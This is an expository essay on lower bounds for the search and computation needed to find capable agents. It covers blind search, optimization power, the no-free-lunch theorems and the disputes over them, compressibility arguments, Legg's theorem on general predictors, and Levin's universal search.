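# Lower Bounds on the Search and Computation Needed to Find Capable Agents

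## What it means to search for an agent of a given quality

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include chess programs, robot controllers, animals, and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Engineers create the most capable artificial agents by training them rather than writing them line by line. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network scores well. In effect, it selects one combination of weights from an enormous number of possible ones. Natural selection among genomes is loosely similar, as is generating a thousand random variants of a program and keeping the best.

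A lower bound on such a search is a proof that no method of a stated kind can find an agent of a given quality with less than a stated amount of some resource, such as variants tried, arithmetic operations performed, or energy used. The bound also covers methods of that kind that nobody has invented yet, so a forecaster can use it to distinguish a temporary inefficiency from a requirement that no such method can avoid.

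Stating such a bound requires a space of candidates (the agents, programs, policies or weight settings that the process chooses among), a score for each candidate, a quality threshold (the score at which a candidate counts as good enough), and a probability distribution over the candidates. The distribution is needed because how rare good candidates are depends on how candidates are drawn. The solution density, written p, is the probability that a candidate drawn from that distribution meets the threshold. If one random chess program in a thousand beats a certain club player, then p is 0.001 for that opponent and that way of generating random programs, and changing either can change p.

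### Blind search

The simplest method is blind search, which draws candidates at random and scores each one without using earlier results. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the expected number of draws E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the searcher always makes one draw and, with probability 1 − p, fails and has to start over. This gives E = 1/p. The actual number of draws varies a good deal around that average. The chance that B independent draws all fail is (1 − p)^B, so when p is small, a blind search has about a 37% chance of still having failed after 1/p draws, and it needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of success.

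Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. The cost then depends on how many standard deviations above the mean the threshold sits:

| Standard deviations above the mean | Expected draws (1/p) | log2(1/p), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 44 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 740 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 21.7 |
| 6 | 1.0 billion | 29.9 |

Each additional standard deviation multiplies the number of draws needed by a larger factor. Going from two to three takes 17 times as many draws, and going from five to six takes 290 times as many. Increasing the number of draws from 740 to 740,000 raises the quality reached from 3 standard deviations to about 4.7, and another thousandfold increase adds only about 1.25 more. Real quality scores may not follow a bell curve that far out, so the figure of a billion in the last row depends on the assumption about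 the tail.

For neural networks the densities can be extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance of getting a small language model, Pythia 31M, by drawing weights from the distribution used to initialize its training. They got about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. That covers only networks whose predictions nearly match this particular model's, so the density of all equally good networks could be far higher, and their estimator tends to underestimate the probability. The choice of distribution also matters. A file of 31 million weights at 32 bits each is about one billion bits long, so choosing every bit at random would be more likely to produce the model than the estimate gives for the initialization distribution, though the chance would still be negligible.

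Sampling can't measure a density that small, because it would take 1/p draws. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead used a random walk through the space of weights, for small image classifiers with two-valued weights. The walk tallies its visits to each accuracy level and applies a correction that makes it less likely to return to the levels it has visited most. Once it visits all levels about equally often, the accumulated correction at each level gives the relative number of networks there.

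### Counting answers

A searcher who can ask better questions than "is this candidate good?" may need far fewer of them. Suppose exactly one of M candidates is right, and the searcher can ask any yes/no question about it. After t questions there are at most 2^t possible sequences of answers. The searcher's final choice depends only on these answers, so it can name at most 2^t different candidates. To be certain of naming the right one, it therefore needs 2^t ≥ M, or t ≥ log2 M. Twenty questions, for example, can distinguish at most 1,048,576 candidates. If every question can split the remaining candidates in half, about log2 M questions are also enough.

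The same counting argument works when many candidates are good enough. If the problem is drawn at random so that any fixed candidate has probability p of being good, a search that receives t yes-or-no answers can end in at most 2^t different choices, and the chance that any of them is good is at most 2^t × p. A 50% chance of success therefore requires at least log2(1/p) − 1 answers. About log2(1/p) bits are also enough to name a solution. If two people share a list of randomly drawn candidates, one can tell the other which is the first good one by giving its position, which is typically around 1/p and so takes about log2(1/p) bits to write.

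An agent that must pick one of m actions in each of n situations has m^n possible policies, so singling one out takes n log2 m bits. For ten situations with four actions each, that is 20 bits. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that if almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, learning which policy is optimal yields the same number of bits about the environment.

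So thirty bits are enough to identify a six-standard-deviation candidate, but blind search needs a billion draws to find one. The same gap appears in machine learning. Pakman and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, describe a "guess-and-check" learner that draws random weights until a network fits the training data. If each draw fits with probability p, the learner makes 1/p guesses on average, while the number of training examples it needs to do well on new data grows only with log(1/p). When p is very small, the learner therefore needs a modest amount of data but an impractical amount of computation.

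### Optimization power

The quantity log2(1/p) is called optimization power. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed it as a gauge of how strongly a process steers the world. The definition requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure on the space of outcomes, which can be a plain count if the space is finite. Then p is the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives p = 1/4, or two bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, replace the count with a default distribution, so p becomes the probability of doing at least this well if the agent does not act.

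Readers objected at once that the metric ignores effort. One complained under Yudkowsky's post that it "contains no reference to the number of trials". Another argued that finding the highest of many peaks looks harder than climbing a single hill, even if the targets are equally small. Yudkowsky answered that the definition was only meant to integrate over a measure, and that a landscape's difficulty depends on who is searching it.

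Commenters on Armstrong (2012), *How to measure optimisation power*, made the complaint more precise. One compared two tasks. The first is to find the y that makes x + y equal a given number, which only takes subtraction. The second is to find truth values that make a given logical formula true, which is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. If a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task, a pocket calculator that does the first gets the same score in bits as a machine that does the second, even though that machine could solve a vast range of hard problems. Another commenter pointed out that exhaustive search gets the maximum score if given enough time. Armstrong replied that resources count implicitly, because a system that runs out of time achieves nothing and scores nothing. This is right for a whole system, including its hardware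 and deadline, but as Armstrong conceded, it means the measure no longer rates the algorithm itself.

The other weak spot is the measure over outcomes. Doubling the space by adding worthless candidates adds one bit of optimization power to every success, even for a method that never looks at the additions. In the comments on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, one reader argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and any distribution that reflects this difference already contains most of what one wanted to measure. The problem is milder for bounds on search, since one can state the distribution. But values of p based on different distributions are not comparable, and optimization power is best read as a measure of the target's size that leaves open how much search or computation is needed to hit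 it.

### What a query is worth

A family of problems in *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) shows most clearly how much the size of a search space can differ from the work needed to search it. The paper studies the search for short programs that generate a given sequence. The search is a form of black-box optimization in which the searcher learns about a candidate only by requesting its score, and each request is a query. The program has k unknown fields with two options each, so one assignment in 2^k is right. The problems vary in coupling width w, the largest number of fields that must change together before the score changes. The minimum expected number of queries is 1 + (k/w)(2^w − 1)/2.

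If k = 30 and w = 1, the score in effect counts the correct fields before the first mistake. The searcher guesses all 30 fields, uses the score to find the first mistake, flips that field and queries again. On average, half the guesses are wrong and each wrong one requires another query, so the search takes 16 queries, including the first. This is fewer than 30 because the score is a number rather than a yes or no, and carries about two bits. With k still at 30, the average rises to 94 queries at w = 5, about 1,500 at w = 10, and about 537 million at w = 30, where the score stays flat until every field is right. The solution density is one in a billion and the optimization power is 30 bits in all four cases.

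*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) draws the same contrast using hiring. An employer who wants people above the median in each of k independent skills has to test about 2^k applicants, and testing all ten billion people on Earth would provide only about 33 bits of selection. Teaching the skills one at a time takes effort roughly proportional to k. But somebody must know how to teach them and be able to tell for each skill separately whether the lesson worked, which in Silva's terms means the coupling width has to be small.

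Silva proves that each bit of structure a designer builds into the search can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. The proof needs rather strict conditions, among them that only one program fits and that the score shows only whether a candidate matches exactly, so the result is not a general law of learning.

In general, the computation a search needs is at least the number of bits it must gain, divided by the bits gained per step, times the computation per step. This formula gives the correct result for blind search. If each candidate passes a pass/fail test with a tiny probability p, the search needs log2(1/p) bits, and each test yields on average only a little more than p × log2(1/p) bits. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1/p tests.

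*The Agent Capability Problem* (Lutati, 2025) presents the formula as a way for an agent to judge whether a task fits its budget before starting. The search has gathered at least the required bits when it stops, so if no step gains more on average than the first, the expected number of steps is at least the required bits divided by the first step's average gain. But the paper defines the required bits as the entropy of a yes/no variable, whether a candidate is good. That entropy never exceeds one bit and shrinks toward zero as solutions get rarer. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.011 bits, whereas identifying a solution takes about ten. The definition therefore contradicts Lutati's remark that rare solutions need more information.

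Lutati's experiments do not give the bound meaningful support. Programs colored random graphs with three colors so that no neighbors matched, and the predicted number of steps never exceeded the actual number in 750 cases. But the reported predictions are 8, 10, 12 and 15 steps for graphs of 8, 10, 12 and 15 vertices, and any search that colors one vertex at a time needs at least that many steps.

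Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) give a sounder version in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*. They assume that the best solution is equally likely to be any of N possibilities and that no step reveals more than b bits about which one it is. Succeeding with probability 1 − δ then takes at least ((1 − δ) log2 N − 1) / b steps. With a billion possibilities, 90% success and one bit per step, the minimum is 26 steps. The theorem holds for a language model, a tree search or any mixture of them, because it doesn't depend on how the searcher works.

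### Kinds of bound

A lower bound can be stated in terms of information, queries, computation or energy. Queries are requests such as scoring a candidate, computation is measured in elementary operations, and energy is measured in joules, usually using Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum heat for erasing a bit. An information bound gives a query bound if the number of bits per answer is capped. A query bound gives a computation bound for the same class of methods, since every query takes at least one operation. A computation bound does not always give a query bound, because a method may have all the information it needs but be unable to use it in a feasible time. For example, a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, so its output can contain all the information needed to recover the input even though the recovery takes impossibly long. Silva shows that if such functions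 exist, every method that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) misses almost all of a certain family of targets, each of which has a short, fast program.

Which methods a bound covers matters just as much. In another of Silva's constructions, a search by score needs (2^k + 1)/2 queries on average. This exponential bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to methods that read the data, which can recover the hidden program from the first term of the sequence with a few arithmetic operations per field.

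Worst-case bounds concern the hardest problem in a class. They are usually proved by imagining an opponent who knows the searcher's strategy and hides the solution where the searcher will look last. Average-case bounds concern the expected amount of search or computation over a stated distribution of problems, and the choice of distribution can determine the result by itself. For example, the no-free-lunch result is that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates. A particular problem may take much less work to solve than either kind of bound.

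Upper bounds are easier to establish because one example is enough. A team that trains an agent with a certain amount of computation has proved that this amount suffices, though a thousandth of it might also have been enough. Theorems can provide upper bounds too. Levin showed in 1973 that a universal search needs at most a constant multiple of 2^L × T steps to find any program that is L bits long and runs in T steps. Silva's system recovered a generating program for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, and each recovery gives an upper bound on the computation needed for that search. Failures are weaker evidence, because a short program may still exist where the system ran out of time, and a different method might find it in seconds.

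## The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, every search method does exactly as well as a blind search that never repeats a query. Blind search is slow, but a searcher that knows nothing about its problem has no general-purpose method that always does better. Wolpert and Macready proved the version for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), and Wolpert had proved one for learning from examples a year earlier.

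### The theorem for search

The 1997 theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. An objective function, hidden from the searcher, gives every candidate a score. The searcher queries one candidate at a time and picks the next one using only the candidates and scores it has seen so far. Repeated queries of the same candidate aren't counted. Performance can be any quantity calculated from the sequence of scores, so it can't include running time.

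Under these assumptions, for any two methods a and b and any sequence d of m scores, Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), where both sums run over every objective function f. The two methods therefore perform equally well on average when all objective functions are equally likely.

With three candidates, A, B and C, and two possible scores, 0 and 1, there are 2^3 = 8 objective functions, few enough to check by hand. One method always queries A, then B, then C. An adaptive method queries A first, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0, and then the remaining candidate.

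| True scores of A, B, C | Scores seen, fixed order | Scores seen, adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both methods produce the same eight sequences, once each, with two swapped between rows. Any measure based on the scores therefore has the same average for both. For example, each method finds a 1 within two queries on six of the eight functions.

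The same is true of every other method. A method always starts with the same candidate, and the scores it has seen so far determine which candidate it tries next. If two functions produced the same full sequence of scores, the method would have tried the same candidates in the same order, so the two functions would give every candidate the same score and be the same function. The eight functions must therefore produce eight different sequences, which is every sequence possible.

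In the general case, there are N candidates and s possible scores. For any method and any sequence of m scores, the sequence determines which m candidates the method visits and what each one scores. The other N − m candidates can have any scores, so exactly s^(N−m) functions produce that sequence, whatever the method. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of methods that don't, so the result covers it too.

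The theorem applies to hill climbing, simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch-and-bound methods because they use the scores of partial solutions. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary neural network training, because training computes the gradient of a known function instead of only scoring candidates.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average number of queries needed to find a good candidate when n of N candidates are good and every arrangement is equally likely. The average is (N + 1)/(n + 1) for every method, which is close to 1/p, where p = n/N, unless n is very small. With one good candidate in a billion, the average is 500 million queries.

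But most objective functions are not like that. Thomas English pointed out that in a function drawn at random, good scores are common and evenly spread, so random sampling works very well. If there are many score levels and all are equally likely, the best of m queries lies on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way down from the top. Ninety-nine queries therefore reach roughly the top 1%, however large the space is. The theorem shows that no method can beat blind search on average, but the number of queries blind search needs depends on the solution density, so the theorem does not imply that this number is large.

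Two methods with equal average performance can still differ in how much they win by on individual functions. Wolpert and Macready construct an example with three candidates and three scores, in which the first method beats the second by two points on one function and never loses by two points on any. The second makes up the difference through smaller wins.

### The theorem for learning

In supervised learning, a learner sees labeled examples and then predicts the labels of new ones. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that every learner has the same expected error on examples outside the training set if all ways of labeling the examples are equally likely and the error is the share of wrong predictions. With two labels, the expected error is one half.

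Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six of them and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. Four labelings of those two are still possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one labeling, one right in two, and neither right in the fourth. A learner that predicts the opposite of every pattern in its data therefore does as well on average as any other.

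The theorems also apply to cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several learning algorithms on held-out data and keeps the best. Keeping the worst works just as well when results are averaged over all targets.

Wolpert noted that some learners do have an advantage when error is measured by quadratic loss. If the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while one that predicts either 0 or 1 averages 0.5. The gain comes from hedging, since the learner still has no information about the new labels.

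Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that averaging uniformly over all labelings amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labeling is equally likely, the labels in the training set are independent of all the others, so the data contain no information about what the learner has to predict. On this view, the theorem shows that a rule which takes only data as input can't succeed on every problem, but not that all learning algorithms are equally reasonable.

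### Which sets of problems give no free lunch

The result does not require a uniform average over every function. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all methods perform equally on a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set.

In the example with A, B and C, the three functions with a single 1 form such a set. If the searcher learns that C is never the good candidate, this rules out one function, and the remaining two do not form a closed set. Querying in the order A, B, C then takes 1.5 queries on average to find the 1, while starting with C takes 2.5.

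Closed sets are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's counting formula, 15 of the 255 nonempty sets of functions are closed when there are three candidates and two scores. With ten candidates, the share is about one in 10^305. Their rarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because counting them this way assumes that every set of functions is equally likely to matter, which is another uniform assumption.

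Igel and Toussaint also give a better argument, which is that in most real problems some candidates are neighbors, and neighbors can't have very different scores. For example, if A, B and C are in a row, each scores 0, 1 or 2, and neighbors' scores can differ by at most 1, then the scores 0, 1, 2 are allowed. Swapping the last two gives 0, 2, 1, which is not allowed because A and B differ by 2. The set of allowed scorings therefore isn't closed under permutation. The same is true for any limit on the difference between neighbors that is smaller than the largest possible difference.

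The result also extends to unequal probabilities, where all methods are equivalent exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. In *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, Streeter (2003) showed that this equivalence fails if the length of the functions' descriptions is limited tightly enough, or if functions with shorter descriptions are more probable. This is because most shuffles of a simple function are not simple.

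When the condition fails, some methods do better than others on some measure, but the difference may be tiny, and the result doesn't identify the better method. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, emphasizes this point most. He used the uniform distribution to show that performance depends on how well a method matches the distribution of problems, not to describe the world. The probability of a given result is a sum over functions, Σ P(f) D(f), where P(f) is the probability of facing the function f and D(f) is the probability that the method produces that result on f. Structure in P(f) helps a searcher only if the searcher's method fits that structure.

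Wolpert supports this with a second theorem, which shows that all methods also perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. The theorem adds less than it seems to, because its proof relies on the average of all distributions being the uniform distribution. It therefore repeats the original assumption, applying it to distributions of problems instead of to problems. The point about matching does not depend on this second theorem.

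### Conservation of information

Some writers have gone further and concluded that any search that beats blind search must have received information about its target in advance. Wolpert and Macready had written that without knowledge of the problem, effective optimization depends on "a fortuitous matching" between method and problem. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show evidence of a designer), used the theorems to argue against evolution in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks then developed the idea more formally in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) and a follow-up paper.

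Suppose blind search succeeds with probability p and another search succeeds with a higher probability q. Dembski and Marks call log2(q/p) the active information of the better search. If p is one in a billion and q is one half, the active information is 28.9 bits. They then ask how anyone found the better search, and treat choosing it as a search of its own.

Suppose the searches in a collection have an average success probability of p. At most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, since a larger fraction would push the average above p. Identifying one of these good searches therefore takes at least log2(q/p) bits, which is the same number of bits that the good search saves.

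George Montañez proved a related bound in *The Famine of Forte* (2017), this time holding the method fixed and varying the problem. A problem consists of a target set of a given size and a string of information that the method can use, such as a record of scores. If the target contains a fraction p of the candidates, then the method's average chance of a hit per query is q or higher on at most a fraction p/q of problems. For example, if the target contains one candidate in a thousand, the method can reach an average chance of one half on at most one problem in 500. The proof relies on the fact that any candidate belongs to a fraction p of all possible targets.

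Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is about what they average over. Montañez's count pairs every target with every information string, including strings unrelated to the target. Dembski and Marks's calculation requires a collection of searches that does no better on average than blind search. The mathematician Olle Häggström objected in 2007 that a uniform distribution is a model assumption and may be false. For genomes it is plainly false. If every assignment of fitness to genomes were equally likely, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would on average be as disruptive as replacing all of it with random letters, but human babies carry dozens of new mutations and usually live.

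Defenders can answer that nature's regularity is then the information that needs explaining. Perhaps it is, but the reason the world has regularities does not affect how many trials a search needs in a world that has them.

The phrase "information in advance" is also ambiguous, since it could mean information about the right answer or knowledge about a class of problems. In Silva's thirty-field problem, when the score counts correct fields up to the first mistake, a simple procedure needs only 16 queries on average. The same procedure works for all 2^30 possible answers, so it starts with no information about which one is right and gets those 30 bits from the scores. The designer supplied knowledge of how the scoring works, which is knowledge about a class of problems. The number of trials can also be vastly larger than the number of bits, so a conservation law for bits does little to determine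 it.

Wolpert also rejected this use of the theorems, calling Dembski's treatment of them "written in jello", according to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*.

### Compressible problems

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are not uniformly distributed and that they have compressibility in common. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Nearly all strings of a given length have almost the maximum complexity, because there are too few short programs to produce more than a small fraction of them. A uniform average over problems is therefore an average over data with almost no pattern.

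They use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose n examples have labels drawn uniformly at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has a cross-entropy on those examples of at least ln C − (ln 2/n)(K + 2 log2 K + log2(1/δ) + c). Cross-entropy is an error measure that equals ln C for uniform guessing, K is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a small constant. The proof treats a classifier as a compression program. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance can be used to store them in fewer bits, but random labels don't compress, so the classifier has to be long enough to cancel the saving. With a million examples, two classes and a classifier of 100,000 bits, the cross-entropy can't fall below about 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one covers the training examples, so it limits memorization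 as well as prediction.

Real data look very different from uniformly random data. A standard compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after Goldblum and colleagues shuffled the data. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. These results rule out uniformly random data, but almost any regularity would be enough to do that.

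Goldblum and colleagues claim that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns across unrelated fields. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small image-recognition networks on the resulting images. The networks did well even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. A guarantee based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

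Language models also showed this preference for simplicity. The team generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, for example 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, favored simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

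They then asked whether the preference exists before training. They had GPT-2 models generate 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 and measured each sequence by the shortest block that produces it when repeated:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
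| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues stress that even untrained models prefer simple sequences. With so many samples, the difference is statistically beyond question, but it is only about 0.4%, while training lowers the average by 38% to 53%. Nearly all of the preference on this test therefore comes from training on text, which requires data and computation. In their tests on shorter sequences, ten symbols long, untrained models do clearly favor the most repetitive patterns.

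The standard answer to the no-free-lunch theorems is that a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions before seeing any data. The theorems do not determine how broad that bias can be. Goldblum and colleagues think that one bias toward simplicity, combined with a flexible model, works for a great many problems, although people often cite the theorems to argue that every problem needs a specially designed learner. Goldblum's team blended a small image network with a large one, adding a penalty for relying on the large one. The blend scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, a small set of images, compared with 72.0% for the large network alone. On the much bigger ImageNet it scored 81.1%, compared with 69.8% for the small network alone. On CIFAR-100, however, it scored 72.0%, below the small network's 75.2%.

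Wolpert replied to earlier arguments of this kind that they assume a distribution of problems that favors short programs, and so are consistent with the theorems. That is true, and Goldblum and colleagues concede that nobody can prove facts about the distribution of real datasets mathematically. The remaining dispute is over how much a researcher has to assume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a way to state this precisely. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses a bias, and learning theory shows that they do well relative to whatever model they receive. Cross-validation beats its opposite in this relative sense, which is not a claim about all possible worlds.

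Choosing the bias can take little data but a lot of computation. Goldblum and colleagues consider using a validation set of 20,000 examples to pick the best of 100 million models. They report with 99% confidence that the winner's error on new data will exceed its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points, though the formula they use gives 2.4. As with the guess-and-check learner, the data needed grow only logarithmically with the number of models, but the procedure still requires training and testing all 100 million, which is why they call it impractical.

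### "General" intelligence

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the theorems to argue against the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Majumdar argues that if AGI means the capacity to learn any task from data, it can't exist, because all learners have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over tasks. On this view, claims about AGI have no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget.

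The first step is valid, but it applies only to generality measured by a uniform average over tasks, which hardly anyone means when they call a system general. That average is taken over lookup tables filled in at random, and no person can learn those either.

The formal results that follow require much less than the no-free-lunch theorems, and some prove less than Majumdar concludes. To show that generality depends on the distribution, Majumdar takes one task that an agent does well and another that it does worse, puts all the probability on one or the other, and sets the pass mark between the agent's two scores. This works for any agent that is not equally good at everything, including one that scores 99% on its worst task and 100% on its best.

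Another theorem states that an agent's average score under the least favorable distribution equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes from this that no agent can count as general under every distribution. But an agent that passes every task in the family has an average above the pass mark under every distribution. The theorem does not rule out such an agent when the family is, for example, all the tasks people do for a living.

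Majumdar also writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy generality, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and an agent currently fails on none, more than 5% of the probability has to move before the agent stops qualifying as general. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the 5% limit.

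The requirement to name a distribution is sound, as it is for the solution density p, but it does not limit how broad the distribution can be. Establishing such a limit requires a different kind of argument, such as Shane Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

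## Legg's theorem on how complex a general predictor must be

Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program that can learn to predict every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over problems that mostly have no pattern, Legg's theorem covers only sequences that some program generates, so each of them has a pattern to learn.

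### Learning to predict a sequence

The sequences are infinite strings of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is a program that takes the symbols so far and always returns a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. Legg puts no limit on the predictor's running time, memory or data, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last mistake.

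By this standard, a short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. A sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition can learn any endlessly repeating string, however long and random the string is, because it can copy the string from earlier data.

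### The sequence that defeats a given predictor

For any predictor p, Legg constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Each symbol is the opposite of what p predicts from the symbols before it. For example, if p first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for flipping its predictions. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p and c is a constant that is the same for all predictors.

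Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn the sequence built to defeat it, so that sequence has complexity above n. The sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) > n − c.

The same limit applies to a predictor p that randomizes its guesses. The program that builds the sequence can estimate p's probabilities and choose the less likely symbol each time, so p does no better than a coin flip.

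### A short predictor that nobody could run

The bound is nearly tight, because Legg also constructs a predictor of n + O(log n) bits that learns all these sequences. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. At each step it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed at least one more symbol than it has observed. It then picks one of these whose output matches the observations and predicts that program's next symbol. Programs that print only finitely many symbols eventually have too little output to be counted, and any program that prints a different sequence eventually fails to match, so from some point on every prediction is right. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so h takes n + 1 bits to write, plus about 2 log2(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends.

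The predictor needs h because no general method can determine whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again. The time it must wait for the slowest of the h programs grows faster than any computable function of n. No procedure can compute h from n, because the predictor would then only have to store n, which takes about log2 n bits, and the theorem rules out such a short predictor. For n = 1,000, h fits in about 130 bytes, but no general procedure can find it and no computer could run the predictor that uses it. The length of an agent's description therefore does not limit the computation needed to find or run the agent.

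In any consistent formal system, there is also a threshold for n beyond which no proof can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Otherwise a short program could search for such a proof and output the predictor it covers, which would describe that predictor in only about log2 n bits. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits and concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Machine learning is already mainly experimental, and engineers who train networks don't rely on such proofs.

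### Levin's universal search

If solutions to a problem are quick to check, a search through all programs has a guaranteed running time. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out that running two algorithms at half speed each takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's universal search extends this idea to all programs at once, giving each program of L bits a fraction 2^−L of the computing time and checking every output. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that if some L-bit program produces a solution in T steps, including the check, the search succeeds within 2^L × T steps.

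The factor 2^L is the 1/p of blind search, since random bits produce a given L-bit program with probability 2^−L. Levin search adds a schedule that keeps slow programs from holding up fast ones. If a program runs for 1,000 steps, Levin search can find it in about a billion steps of search when it is 20 bits long, but may take 10^33 when it is 100 bits long.

For any given program, the factor stays the same as the problem instances grow, so computer scientists call the method optimal up to a constant. But a capable agent's program is likely to be long, and then that constant accounts for most of the computation. Hutter's variant reduces the factor to 5 for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time, but it adds a one-time computation that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on this added computation exceeds 10^300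 steps.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) discusses the open question of whether the constant has to be large. Every bit that the programming language wastes doubles the search time, so a language in which useful programs are short would make the search much faster. Levin suspects that human brains have something like such a language built in, since they evolved for jumping in trees and yet proved Fermat's theorem. Formally, he asks whether, for every algorithm that solves a search problem such as coloring graphs with three colors, there is another that is ten times faster on infinitely many instances. Nobody knows, so 2^L × T is an upper bound without a matching lower bound. Levin recalls that Kolmogorov once challenged mathematicians over the common belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n^2 steps, and Anatoly Karatsuba soon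 found a faster method.

### What the theorem requires of practical agents

No practical agent needs to learn every sequence up to some complexity. The sequence that a predictor fails to learn is built from the predictor's own code, and the predictor can still do well on everything its users care about.

The theorem also depends on sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. That covers any long sequence that a real computer could generate, so the predictor doesn't have to get longer to learn these. Its running time does grow, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. After 100 symbols, each guess takes about 6 × 10^60 steps.

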